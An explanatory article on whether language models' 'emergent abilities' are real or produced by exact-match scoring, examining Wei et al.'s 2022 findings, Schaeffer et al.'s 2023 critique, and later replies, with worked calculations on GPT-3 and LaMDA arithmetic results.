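LaMDA is a family of Google language models built for dialogue. By this count 67 tasks, nearly a third, were emergent, compared with the 5% that BIG-Bench's organisers had called breakthroughs. Part of the difference may come from the later PaLM models, which were the first to do well on 42 of the tasks. The rest probably comes from the test, because Wei and colleagues asked whether a score had risen above chance, which is a looser condition than high breakthroughness. They acknowledged that "near-random" was subjective,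 and they kept only labels that both sorters confidently agreed on. Judgements still differed between teams. Berti and colleagues name identifying chemical elements among the tasks with high breakthroughness, while Wei and colleagues listed it as smoothly increasing.

Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which types of task were emergent. Tasks tagged as arithmetic or mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent curves, which surprised them because some of the first examples were arithmetic tasks. Areas such as analogical reasoning and social reasoning had the highest shares.

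Berti and colleagues say academic papers use this definition more than any other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still defines emergent abilities this way, while noting that Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that they appear suddenly.

### What the arithmetic and unscrambling plots contained

Wei and colleagues' best-known plots have training computation on the horizontal axis and show GPT-3 alongside other model families. The arithmetic and unscrambling curves in them come from BIG-Bench tests that gave each model only two worked examples, not from the similar tests in the GPT-3 paper. The arithmetic test mixed three-digit addition, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, which Brown and colleagues had tested separately with 50 examples. The word test asked for a word from its scrambled letters, while Brown and colleagues had used five separate word tasks with 100 examples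 each.

The models are the eight GPT-3 sizes from 2020 and thirteen LaMDA sizes from 2.1 million to 137 billion parameters. A separate table of thresholds in the same paper does use the 2020 GPT-3 scores. Wei and colleagues gave these thresholds for arithmetic:

| Test | Model that first left the floor | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench arithmetic, two examples | GPT-3 13B | about 2 × 10^22 |
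| BIG-Bench arithmetic, two examples | LaMDA 68B | about 10^23 |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction, 2020 test | GPT-3 13B | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction, 2020 test | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10^23 |

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gave no separate figures for unscrambling words and said only that the ability emerged at around the same scale as arithmetic. LaMDA models with up to about 27 billion parameters had error rates of nearly 100% on both tasks.

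These thresholds mark the first model that scored clearly above the floor, not the point where most of the gain occurred. In 2020, the 13B GPT-3 model solved only about 8% of three-digit additions. The term "near-random" is also inexact for the smaller models. A program that always answered 999, the most common sum, would get about 2 of 2,000 problems right, while the 6.7B model got 18 and even the 350M model got 9. By a strict statistical test, some of this ability was already present well below 13 billion parameters.

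From 17 million parameters up, no LaMDA model is more than 3.4 times the size of the one before it, so the abrupt rise in its scores can't be explained by a gap like the 13.5-fold one between the two largest GPT-3 models. But the amount of training text also more than doubled at each step where the scores rose sharply, from 132 billion tokens for the 29B model to 292 billion for the next and 674 billion for the largest. The 29B LaMDA model and the 13B GPT-3 model took the same amount of computation to train, about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, yet only the GPT-3 model scored above the floor. So the amount of computation did not set the threshold by itself.

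Wei and colleagues noted 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM 62B beat chance while GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B did not, although PaLM 62B was smaller and took less computation to train. They suggested two possible reasons, better training text and PaLM's splitting of numbers into digits. They did not claim that any ability requires a fixed model size.

Whether arithmetic or unscrambling counted as "emergent" also depended on the test, and probably on the prompt. Wei and colleagues listed BIG-Bench's "simple arithmetic" as smoothly increasing, the mixed test above as emergent and "multistep arithmetic" as flat. They put a fourth test, "arithmetic", under "other" because scores began rising sharply at 1 billion parameters. They listed BIG-Bench's "cycled letters" as flat for every model, including PaLM, yet GPT-3's score had risen steadily to 37.9% on a task that Brown and colleagues called by the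 same name. The number of examples in the prompt is a likely reason, since Brown and colleagues gave 100 and the four BIG-Bench plots used two.

### The caveats in the original paper

Wei and colleagues raised the possibility that the scoring rule made the improvement look more abrupt than it was. If a long answer earns credit only when every token is right, small gains on each token may not raise the score until the whole answer is correct. They thought something similar might happen in arithmetic. But they considered the scoring rule at best an incomplete explanation, because abrupt rises also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where a model does not have to write a long answer.

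In one of two checks, "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" compared scores with cross-entropy loss on six tasks that were emergent in LaMDA, including arithmetic and unscrambling. The loss fell on all six while the scores were still near random, which meant that the small models were getting better before their scores rose.

This is strong evidence that something improves before the scores do. But on the three tasks where the model had to write its answer, Wei and colleagues also saw an "elbow" in the loss, where its rate of decline changed at the same point that the score began to rise. The scoring rule may therefore not account for the whole shape of the curves.

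The results on the multiple-choice tasks were less clear. Loss fell for both the right and wrong options, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The falling loss on the right answer was therefore partly due to this change rather than to better knowledge. The losses on the right and wrong options diverged only at a certain scale, where accuracy also rose substantially. One of these tasks had only 32 questions, so its curve could be noisy.

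For their other check, Wei and colleagues scored three of the written-answer tasks with BIG-Bench's alternative metrics, some of which give partial credit for text that overlaps with the correct answer. The jumps remained, and Berti and colleagues count arithmetic among the tasks where they did. But this test is weaker for arithmetic than it sounds. Wei and colleagues left out the unscrambling task because metrics that give credit word by word make no sense when the answer is a single word. A sum is also a single word in that sense, so a number with one wrong digit would get no more credit than a wild guess. None of this measured how close the models came to the right digits, which Schaeffer and colleagues took up in 2023.

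### Why "unpredictable" says more than "steep"

A steep curve can be easy to predict, like the invented one in which the score quadrupled whenever the size did. Saying that nobody could have predicted a rise from smaller models is a stronger claim than saying the rise was steep, because it rules out every forecast based on anything measurable in those models. The claim would be false if even one method reliably worked, so a failed forecast does not prove it.

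Wei and colleagues mostly made the narrower claim that one cannot predict emergent abilities "simply by extrapolating" the performance of smaller models. That claim nearly follows from the definition, because if the small models all score about zero, a line through their scores stays at about zero. It does not rule out forecasting from other measurements, such as the loss, which differed among the small models even when their scores did not. Wei and colleagues did not try to build such a forecast, and they reported that their analysis offered no straightforward indicator of when an ability would emerge.

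Results on related tasks could also give warning. GPT-3's scores on shorter sums rose at smaller model sizes, so a forecaster could have expected scores on longer sums to rise later, in order of length. This pattern would not have shown the model size at which each score would rise, but it would have been more informative than the four-digit curve alone.

Some forecasts were wrong, though. When GPT-3 failed at WiC, a test of word meaning, Brown and colleagues suspected its design or training objective and proposed a model that reads in both directions. Google later trained PaLM without that change, and its WiC score jumped well above chance between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, with both sizes trained on 780 billion tokens.

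Defining emergence by what smaller models lack also makes it depend partly on which models people have tested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* describes a world in which people only ever used models large enough to have an ability, so nobody knew how smaller ones performed. No one there would call the ability emergent, though the large models would be the same as ours.

Predictability matters more than steepness for the safety argument, because a developer who knew that an ability would appear at a certain size could prepare for it, however steep the curve. Wei and colleagues described their 45 tasks with flat curves as candidates for future emergence, but they had no way to tell which ones a larger model would learn, or at what size.

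## The 2023 argument that the metric makes the curves sharp

Wei and colleagues suspected that exact match exaggerates how suddenly a model improves, but they thought it could explain only part of the pattern. In April 2023 three Stanford researchers, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argued that the scoring rule probably explained the whole pattern. Their paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Schaeffer had become suspicious during a lecture, when he noticed that emergent abilities seemed to appear under only a few scoring methods, according to Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023).

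Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that a model's chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with size, and that exact-match scoring turns this smooth rise into a steep one. They also attributed the sharp curves to tests too short to measure the low scores of small models, and to the evaluation of too few large models.

### From loss to exact match

Their derivation starts with a power law like the one Kaplan and colleagues had measured, but applies it to the tokens of the answer:

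loss(N) = (c / N)^a

N is the number of parameters. The constant a sets how fast the loss falls, and c is the value of N at which the loss equals 1. Schaeffer and colleagues used the power law as an illustration, and their argument requires only that the loss fall smoothly as N grows.

Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability p of the right token:

p(N) = e^(−loss(N))

Suppose the answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p regardless of the others. The chance of getting all of them right is then p multiplied by itself L times:

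exact match ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss(N))

Schaeffer and colleagues also considered token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. If the answer has the right length, the expected distance is about L × (1 − p), which changes in proportion to p. For a five-token answer the two metrics give:

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
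|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 points to the exact-match score, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. Each increase lowers the expected number of wrong tokens by one.

The derivation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that they are not, but kept the assumption because the resulting curves looked like the published ones. The derivation also calculates accuracy from the average loss, which can be inaccurate. For example, if a model gives the right token a probability of 1 on half the problems and 0.01 on the other half, its average loss is 2.3. The formula turns that into an accuracy of 10%, although the model would get about half the problems right.

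The formula also assumes that the model picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, but evaluators often have the model write its most probable token every time. The model then always writes a digit with a 40% probability if no other digit has a higher one, and never writes it if another has 45%.

### A longer answer moves the curve without steepening it

In the formula, multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as shrinking every model by a fixed factor, L^(1/a). Scaling plots usually have a logarithmic size axis, so the curve for a longer answer has exactly the same shape as the curve for a one-token answer but is shifted to the right.

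The curve is steepest where the exact-match score is about 37%. There, a doubling of model size adds about 25.5 × a percentage points, where a is the exponent, regardless of answer length. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured, 0.076, a doubling adds at most about 2 points. Slides from a Stanford reading group (2026) show how abrupt the formula's curve can be, but they use an exponent of 10.

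Answer length still affects how a plot looks. With a one-token answer, the low part of the curve may fall at model sizes smaller than anyone trained, so the plot shows only a gradual climb. If a is 1, a five-token answer moves the curve right by a factor of five, and the low part appears as a flat stretch before the rise. The flat stretch also raises BIG-Bench's breakthroughness score, because it makes the median step smaller.

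Miranda told the outlet AIhub in 2024 that the formula predicts sharp jumps even for one-token answers, and that longer answers should make the jumps worse. He is right about one-token answers if the exponent is large. Longer answers do lengthen the flat stretch of the curve, but they don't make the climb faster.

The argument therefore depends on how fast the loss falls on the answer tokens of one task. Schaeffer and colleagues cited scaling laws to justify assuming that this loss falls smoothly, but those laws mostly describe averages over large amounts of text. Only experiments can show whether the loss on addition is smooth too.

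### Tests on four GPT-3 models

Schaeffer and colleagues could test GPT-3 because OpenAI let outside users send it questions. In March 2023 the available sizes were 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B. The 13B model was missing, which left a 26-fold gap between 6.7B and 175B. In the 2020 results, two-digit addition had improved fastest inside that gap, between 6.7B and 13B.

It is also unclear whether Schaeffer and colleagues used the 2020 models. They refer to "the InstructGPT/GPT-3 family" without stating which versions they used. InstructGPT is OpenAI's name for GPT-3 models with extra training in following instructions. That training could change arithmetic scores, so their curves may not match the 2020 table even at the same model sizes.

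They gave the models two tasks, multiplying a pair of two-digit numbers and adding a pair of four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained two solved examples, compared with 50 in 2020. They made three predictions:

- Scoring the same answers by token edit distance should give a smooth curve.
- A larger test should show that small models score above chance even by exact match.
- Longer answers should lower exact match by a roughly constant factor per token, and should raise edit distance by a roughly constant amount.

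When the answer had four or five digits, the exact-match curves were flat and then steep, but scoring the same answers by edit distance showed gradual improvement. Only the scoring can account for the difference. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted results for both the most probable answer and randomly sampled answers, which partly deals with the problem of how the model picks its tokens.

Four points can't show much about the shape of a curve, however smooth it looks, particularly when the last two are a factor of 26 apart. Edit distance can also fall for reasons unrelated to addition. About half the sums of two four-digit numbers have five digits, and all of those begin with 1, so a model that learned only this would get a lower edit distance without being able to add.

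Edit distance doesn't measure how close a number is to the right answer, either. The sum 9923 + 617 is 10540. If each digit is a token, 10541 and 20540 are both one edit away, though one is off by 1 and the other by 10,000. Stanford HAI's article illustrates the harshness of exact match with an answer that is "off by one digit". Such an answer does score better under edit distance than a completely wrong one, but getting the most important digits right earns no extra credit.

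To check the second prediction, the researchers generated more test problems but did not state how many. All four models then scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor as answers got longer.

Test size matters because compounding makes the scores so small. By the formula, a model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 20% of the time has an exact-match score of 0.032%, or about 32 problems in 100,000. On a test of 2,000 problems, it would solve none about half the time.

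The larger tests confirm that zeros on small tests can be misleading, but they are weaker evidence against a steep rise, because chance is close to zero on these tasks and Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the new scores on a logarithmic vertical axis. On a linear axis, a score of 0.03% would look like zero next to a score of 80%.

### BIG-Bench, metric by metric

Most of the other models with claimed emergent abilities were private, so the researchers used published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if an ability really appeared suddenly, it should appear suddenly under any reasonable metric. If the choice of metric caused the sudden rises, those rises should be concentrated in a few metrics.

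Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo calculated the breakthroughness score for every combination of task, metric and model family. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. They then checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand. Those abilities appeared under only four metrics, and more than 92% of them appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grade, the usual right-or-wrong scoring of the model's most probable option.

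The 92% figure should be compared with the share of all cases that were scored by exact match or multiple-choice grade. These are the obvious metrics for any task with one right answer, so they would account for many of the emergent cases even if the metric had no effect. Many of the other metrics seem to have been made for particular tasks, with names such as "gender_minority_bias_score" and "targets_reached". It isn't surprising that no emergent abilities were found with a measure of bias used on very few tasks.

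Schaeffer and colleagues also argued that with enough combinations of tasks, metrics and model families, some curves will look abrupt by luck. They estimated about a million combinations from at least 220 tasks, roughly 40 metrics per task and 10 families, but those numbers multiply to about 88,000. The concern still applies with that many combinations, but it doesn't show how many of the claimed abilities were flukes. Luck is a poor explanation for the GPT-3 arithmetic curves, because ten related tests rose in an orderly sequence.

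Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument directly on LaMDA, whose outputs were available. They picked tasks on which LaMDA looked emergent by multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score. For a question with two options, this is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right option, so lower is better. A model that raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.45 to 0.55 gets grades of 0, 0, 0 and 1, but Brier scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.30 and 0.20. The sudden rises on the LaMDA tasks disappeared under the Brier score.

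The steep rise here comes from the threshold at which the right option overtakes the others, not from compounding, because the model chooses an option instead of writing several tokens. The threshold can explain a sharp rise on a whole test only if many questions cross it at about the same model size, which requires them to be similarly hard for the model.

The Brier score can also improve when a model learns nothing about the answers. Suppose a small model gives a probability of 0.9 to one of two options, chosen at random. It is right half the time, and its average Brier score is 0.41. A larger model that gives 0.5 to both options is also at chance, but its Brier score is better, at 0.25. Wei and colleagues had found that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities, so some of the smooth improvement may come from that change alone. The Brier score also doesn't always smooth the curve.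 *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a turning point on the MMLU exam questions that remained under this metric.

### Producing the effect in vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues next tested their argument in reverse, by choosing harsh metrics to try to create sudden abilities in three kinds of network that process images. They knew of no reports of such abilities in image models.

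| Network and images | Ordinary measure | Harsh measure |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a small image classifier, on handwritten digits | Share of digits it identified | Share of sets of 6, 8 or 10 digits with no mistakes |
| Transformers, the design that GPT-3 uses, on handwritten characters | Share of characters they identified | Share of sets of three characters with no mistakes |
| Autoencoders, which compress a picture and rebuild it, on small photographs | Average squared error | Share of pictures with an error below a cutoff, such as 0.003 |

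The ordinary measures improved gradually with network size, while the strict ones stayed flat and then rose steeply. The digit experiment follows the compounding formula closely because the digits in a set are separate images. Classifiers that identify 60%, 80%, 95% and 99% of digits correctly would get all ten in a set right 0.6%, 11%, 60% and 90% of the time, respectively.

The autoencoder result shows a sharp change without compounding. If most pictures have similar errors, a small improvement in the average error can bring many of them below the cutoff at once. The effect appeared only for particular cutoffs, which the researchers chose to produce it. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general mechanism, in which a pass rate can jump even though the hidden score behind it changes continuously.

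Miranda described this as an interventional experiment, since the researchers changed only the metric and observed the effect. It proves that a metric can create an apparent jump, but it can't show that metrics created the jumps in language models, because a sudden change in ability would look the same on an exact-match plot.

### The formula applied to the 2020 scores

Inverting the compounding formula also gives the accuracy on each part of an answer from a published exact-match score. If every answer to a three-digit addition consisted of three independent digits, the accuracy per digit would be the cube root of the score. The table gives this calculation for the few-shot scores, and the equivalent for answers of one or two tokens.

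| Model | Solved, of 2,000 | If one token | If two tokens | If three digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 3 | 0.0015 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 350M | 9 | 0.0045 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 760M | 6 | 0.0030 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1.3B | 11 | 0.0055 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 2.7B | 15 | 0.0075 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 6.7B | 18 | 0.0090 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 13B | 168 | 0.084 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 175B | 1,608 | 0.804 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The scores in the three-digit column rise less abruptly than the original scores. The smaller models no longer appear stuck at zero, and the last step goes from 0.44 to 0.93 instead of from 8% to 80%. That is a gain of 13 points per doubling of model size, down from 19.

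A bend remains, however, between 6.7B and 13B. Accuracy per digit rises by about 1 point per doubling from 2.7B to 6.7B, and by 24 points per doubling from 6.7B to 13B. The bend is larger still with one solved example in the prompt instead of 50, where accuracy per digit at the three largest sizes is 0.21, 0.54 and 0.87. Accounting for compounding makes the curve less steep, but accuracy still accelerates suddenly at a size where the models are not yet good at the task.

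The exponent a also measures the bend. It is calculated from the ratio of the logarithms of two scores, so the assumed number of tokens cancels out. For three-digit addition, the exponent is 0.06 between 1.3B and 6.7B parameters, 0.97 between 6.7B and 13B, and 0.93 between 13B and 175B. Two power laws with a break at around 6.7B would fit these scores well, but no single power law would, whatever number of tokens is assumed.

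Luck in the small counts doesn't affect these numbers much. If the 6.7B model had solved 30 problems instead of 18, the exponents on either side of it would be 0.13 and 0.80. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a rival explanation by Ethan Caballero and colleagues, who attribute emergent abilities to real breaks in the power law. They accept that both explanations could be true, with some abilities appearing abruptly and others only seeming to. Three-digit addition looks more like a break in the power law.

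The break shows that compounding is not the only cause of the curve's steepness. Something made the models improve much faster on these sums from about 6.7B onward, and the scoring rule exaggerated that improvement. The break doesn't refute the broader claim that performance on each token improves continuously, because a smooth loss can also bend.

#### How far the inferred digit accuracy can be trusted

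About half of the sums have four digits, because two random numbers from 0 to 999 add up to 1,000 or more 49.95% of the time. Allowing for the extra digit raises the last three values from 0.21, 0.44 and 0.93 to 0.24, 0.48 and 0.94, but the curve still bends. The extra digit is always a 1, so it is probably easier to get right than the others, which would make the true correction smaller.

The assumption of independent errors matters more. If the 13B model had added correctly on 8.4% of the problems and written random digits on the rest, its accuracy per digit would have been about 18%, not the 44% that the formula gives. If instead every wrong answer had only one wrong digit, the 13B model would have got 69% of digits right and the 6.7B model 67%, with no bend between them. The published score is consistent with both cases.

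The models' answers would settle the matter, but the 2020 table contains only scores. Schaeffer and colleagues complained more generally that research suffers when companies keep models and their outputs private.

At the lowest scores, the cube root is calculated from very few correct answers. The smallest model solved three problems, so with ordinary sampling variation its true score could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.44%, which corresponds to an accuracy per digit between 0.07 and 0.16. Writing random digits would give 0.10, which is within that range. The apparent dip at 760M comes from a difference of three problems.

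The formula's example is an addition with L output digits, but GPT-3 wrote its answers in tokens, and its tokenizer often makes a three-digit answer a single token. In that case there are no per-token accuracies to multiply together. The accuracy per token is the same as the score, and the curve stays as steep as Brown and colleagues drew it.

In the 2020 scores, the 175B model's accuracy per digit falls from 0.93 on three-digit addition to 0.71 on four-digit and 0.62 on five-digit. If only compounding were at work, it would stay the same as the numbers got longer.

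### Steepness, usefulness and forecasting

In their May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. They weakened this in the conference version to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". In both versions they say that language models might still have emergent abilities, and in the conference version they list this first among the limitations.

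The final wording fits the evidence better. The experiments show that a steep exact-match curve isn't enough to establish a sudden change in the model, since the same answers can give a gradual curve under another metric, and that a score of zero on a short test doesn't mean the model can't do the task. For the two arithmetic tasks, at four model sizes, partial credit rose gradually while exact match rose abruptly. The experiments don't establish that the models' underlying progress was always smooth. Zhao and colleagues later found separate clusters of good and bad results among small addition models even with a continuous measure.

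Calling the steep curve a "mirage" also suggests that partial credit is the truer measure, but that depends on what people need the answer for. An accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit, so exact match describes the model's usefulness to an accountant quite well. For that work, the model goes from useless to useful over a narrow range of sizes, however gradually the digits improve. Miranda argued that a high-school student who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit, because nobody concludes from one mistake that the student can't do mathematics. Partial credit is suited to judging what a student has understood.

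Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the best metric depends on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether people's judgements of quality have thresholds. In its slides, the Stanford reading group questioned whether the abilities people care about vary smoothly with the probability of each token. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper pointed out that an AI able to design 90% of a pathogen might be harmless, while one able to design all of it would not be. For that kind of ability, the steep curve is the one that matters, and a smooth measure is useful only if it gives warning.

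Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." This claim goes well beyond the evidence from two arithmetic tasks and a set of benchmark scores. The researchers called their smooth curves "predictable", but they did not fit a curve to the smaller models and use it to forecast a larger one. They also chose edit distance and the Brier score after seeing the steep curves, though partial credit is an ordinary idea that someone could have had beforehand.

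The 2020 scores allow a rough version of the missing test. The scores of two smaller models determine the exponent in the compounding formula, which then gives a forecast of the exact-match score at 175B. The forecast is the same for any assumed number of tokens. The table gives the results in percent, using either the 1.3B and 6.7B models or the 6.7B and 13B models.

| Task | Forecast from 1.3B and 6.7B | Forecast from 6.7B and 13B | Measured at 175B |
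|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80 | 76 | 71.2 |
| 2-digit subtraction | 54 | 99 | 98.9 |
| 3-digit addition | 2 | 82 | 80.4 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 5 | 83 | 94.2 |
| 4-digit addition | no forecast possible | 5 | 25.5 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 18 | 12 | 29.2 |

The formula does surprisingly well on three-digit addition when it uses the 13B model. From the 6.7B model's score of 0.9% and the 13B model's 8.4%, it forecasts 82% for the largest model, which scored 80.4%. The forecast is fairly stable, since it would have been 86% or 77% if the 6.7B model had solved 13 or 25 problems instead of 18. A straight line through the same two scores on the usual logarithmic size axis would have given about 38%. This is the best case for the claim that steep curves can be predictable, and it uses only exact-match scores.

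Without the 13B model, the forecast for three-digit addition is 2%. The formula works only once a model has passed the bend, and the smaller models' scores did not show where the bend would come. For four-digit addition, the forecast falls 20 points short even with the 13B model included. A measure with partial credit might have given earlier warning in 2020, if the smaller models were getting more digits right before they got whole sums right. Testing that would require the smaller models' answers, or the probabilities they gave to each token of the correct sums.

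## Replies and new tests, 2023 to 2026

Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that scores for the same arithmetic answers rise abruptly under exact match and more gradually under a partial-credit metric. This left open whether the gradual metric is better, whether every abrupt curve has a gradual counterpart, and whether a forecaster could use the gradual curve to predict the abrupt rise. The replies concentrated on these questions. Most of their evidence comes from models other than GPT-3, so it bears only indirectly on the 2020 arithmetic and word-scrambling curves.

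### When only a whole answer counts

In his 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei accepted that some steep curves become gradual under another metric. He didn't think this made them less significant, because people often want an exact match. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei saw little use in rewarding it and thought any scale of partial credit would be arbitrary. He wanted benchmarks to reward the behaviour people care about, since researchers tend to optimize whatever a benchmark rewards.

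This is a fair defence of exact match for GPT-3's sums and unscrambled words, but it doesn't settle why the curves are steep. A model could become useful abruptly because something inside it changed abruptly, or because steady improvement reached the level people need, and the exact-match curve could look the same in both cases.

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak illustrated this kind of steady improvement with an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump rises steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as that height approaches a metre. If her jumps vary with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, she clears the hurdle about 2% of the time when her average jump is 90 centimetres, half the time when it is 100, and about 98% of the time when it is 110.

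He still didn't conclude that all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, consist of steps that must all succeed. The chances of getting each step right multiply, like the chances of getting each token right in Schaeffer and colleagues' formula. But partial credit doesn't remove the problem in a chain of reasoning, because one wrong step can throw off everything after it.

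Barak also doubted that people can always split a task into predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved it. Someone might predict the exact loss of a model trained with N operations and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model trained with N/10 operations cannot. Addition is easier to split than most tasks because its parts are digits and carries, and anyone with GPT-3's answers could score each column separately.

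One of his examples goes against the idea that loss is always smooth. He and five co-authors had trained a network to learn parities, that is, to work out whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are switched on. Both the error and the loss dropped abruptly, while the network's weights on the relevant inputs grew more gradually. Those weights provided a gradual measure, but using it required knowing which inputs mattered.

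### Redrawing the size axis

Some critics had blamed the steep curves on the logarithmic size axis. Wei redrew a plot from the 2022 paper with a linear axis and still found a jump between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. For the same check on the 2020 GPT-3 scores, the table gives the gain in percentage points per additional billion parameters, which is the slope of the curve on a linear axis.

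| Task | 2.7B to 6.7B | 6.7B to 13B | 13B to 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Random insertion | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 2-digit addition | 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.3 |
| 3-digit addition | 0.04 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 4-digit addition | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The slope for two-digit addition increases about ninefold at the step from 6.7B to 13B, and the slope for three-digit addition about thirtyfold. The logarithmic axis did not create these bends, but it does affect how the last step looks. The rise in three-digit addition from 8% to 80% looks very steep on the usual logarithmic plot, but on a linear axis it spans 162 billion parameters and is shallower than the step before it.

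Wei also defended the logarithmic axis as the natural default, because developers increase model size by multiples. Each LaMDA model is about twice the size of the previous one, and each PaLM model is about eight times the size.

Another objection was that training models of enough different sizes would make the curve smooth, since a single extra parameter can't take a model from guessing to 90% accuracy. Wei thought this reasonable in theory, but replied that performance would still be flat below some size and rise above it, and that extrapolating from the flat part would not predict the rise. He noted that GPT-4's loss on some evaluations could be predicted from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, while other behaviours were unpredictable even from models trained with half the computation.

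### Abrupt changes under continuous measures

Wei also argued that not every steep curve has a smooth counterpart. On a BIG-Bench task in which the model writes words in the International Phonetic Alphabet, for example, the cross-entropy loss still had a large kink that would be hard to predict. On BIG-Bench's mixed arithmetic test, "modified arithmetic", he found the loss only "slightly smoother" than the score. These loss curves came from LaMDA, so they don't show how GPT-3's loss on sums behaved.

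Berti and colleagues' survey lists four tasks whose scaling curves stayed abrupt under partial-credit metrics: phonetic transliteration, identifying chemical elements, French–English translation and "module arithmetic", which appears to be the same modified arithmetic test. The arithmetic case is the least convincing, because the partial-credit metrics in the 2022 paper gave no credit for a nearly correct number. For translation, the survey also cites Jacob Steinhardt, who found a jump in French-to-English BLEU scores. If he meant GPT-3's zero-shot scores, including a single worked example in the prompt removes the jump.

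Berti and colleagues also criticize Schaeffer and colleagues for counting a BIG-Bench combination of task, metric and model family as emergent only if its breakthroughness score was above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a breakthroughness score of only 8.5, despite the leap at the end. Berti and colleagues think scores from 20 to 100 might reasonably count too. Among the 2020 curves, a cutoff of 100 would include three-digit addition but exclude random insertion and two-digit addition, the latter of which had the fastest gain per doubling of any task.

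#### A threshold in the training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues make the most detailed case for abrupt changes under continuous metrics. They trained three main models, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 tasks in English and Chinese. They also trained 28 smaller models on varying amounts of text.

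Scores from models of different sizes fell on the same curve when plotted against training loss instead of model size. On eight tasks, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These were the MMLU exam questions, C-Eval (a Chinese equivalent), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

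Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability of the correct option turned upward at the same threshold. The Brier score was already improving before the threshold, but only towards the level of guessing. On a four-option question, a model that always gives each option a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75, and no model beat that until its loss reached the threshold.

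They applied the same check to the LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had made sudden rises disappear. Assuming that the published scores were divided by the number of options, they calculated that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. This strengthens the case that the smaller models improved smoothly because their probabilities became less extreme, not because they were learning. It does not affect the edit-distance results on GPT-3's sums.

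Even so, the threshold that Du and colleagues found is a corner and not a cliff. Past it, scores climbed gradually as the loss fell. They proposed to call an ability emergent if models with a higher training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. To turn a loss threshold η into a model size, they used a scaling law with a floor:

L(N) = L_∞ + (N_0 / N)^α

N is the number of parameters, L_∞ is the lowest loss that any size could reach, and N_0 and α are constants. The ability then appears when

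N ≥ N_0 × (η − L_∞)^(−1/α)

A small error in the loss threshold makes a large difference to the model size needed to reach it. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 and no floor on the loss, reaching a threshold of 2.1 instead of 2.2 requires a model nearly twice as large.

It is unclear whether the threshold reflects knowledge or learning the multiple-choice format. Zhao and colleagues attribute abrupt gains on MMLU to learning the format. Du and colleagues partly answered this, since scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. They suspected that MMLU and the word problems were harder.

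Du and colleagues did not test GPT-3, and loss values aren't comparable between models with different tokenizers and training text, so their threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to the 2020 models. The tasks that improved smoothly in their study, TriviaQA and HellaSwag, were also the smoothest in the GPT-3 table. But a single threshold could not explain GPT-3's arithmetic results, because accuracy rose sharply at different model sizes depending on the length of the sums. Du and colleagues also used continuous metrics only for exam questions. They scored the mathematical problems by exact match after the models wrote out their reasoning, a situation in which errors compound.

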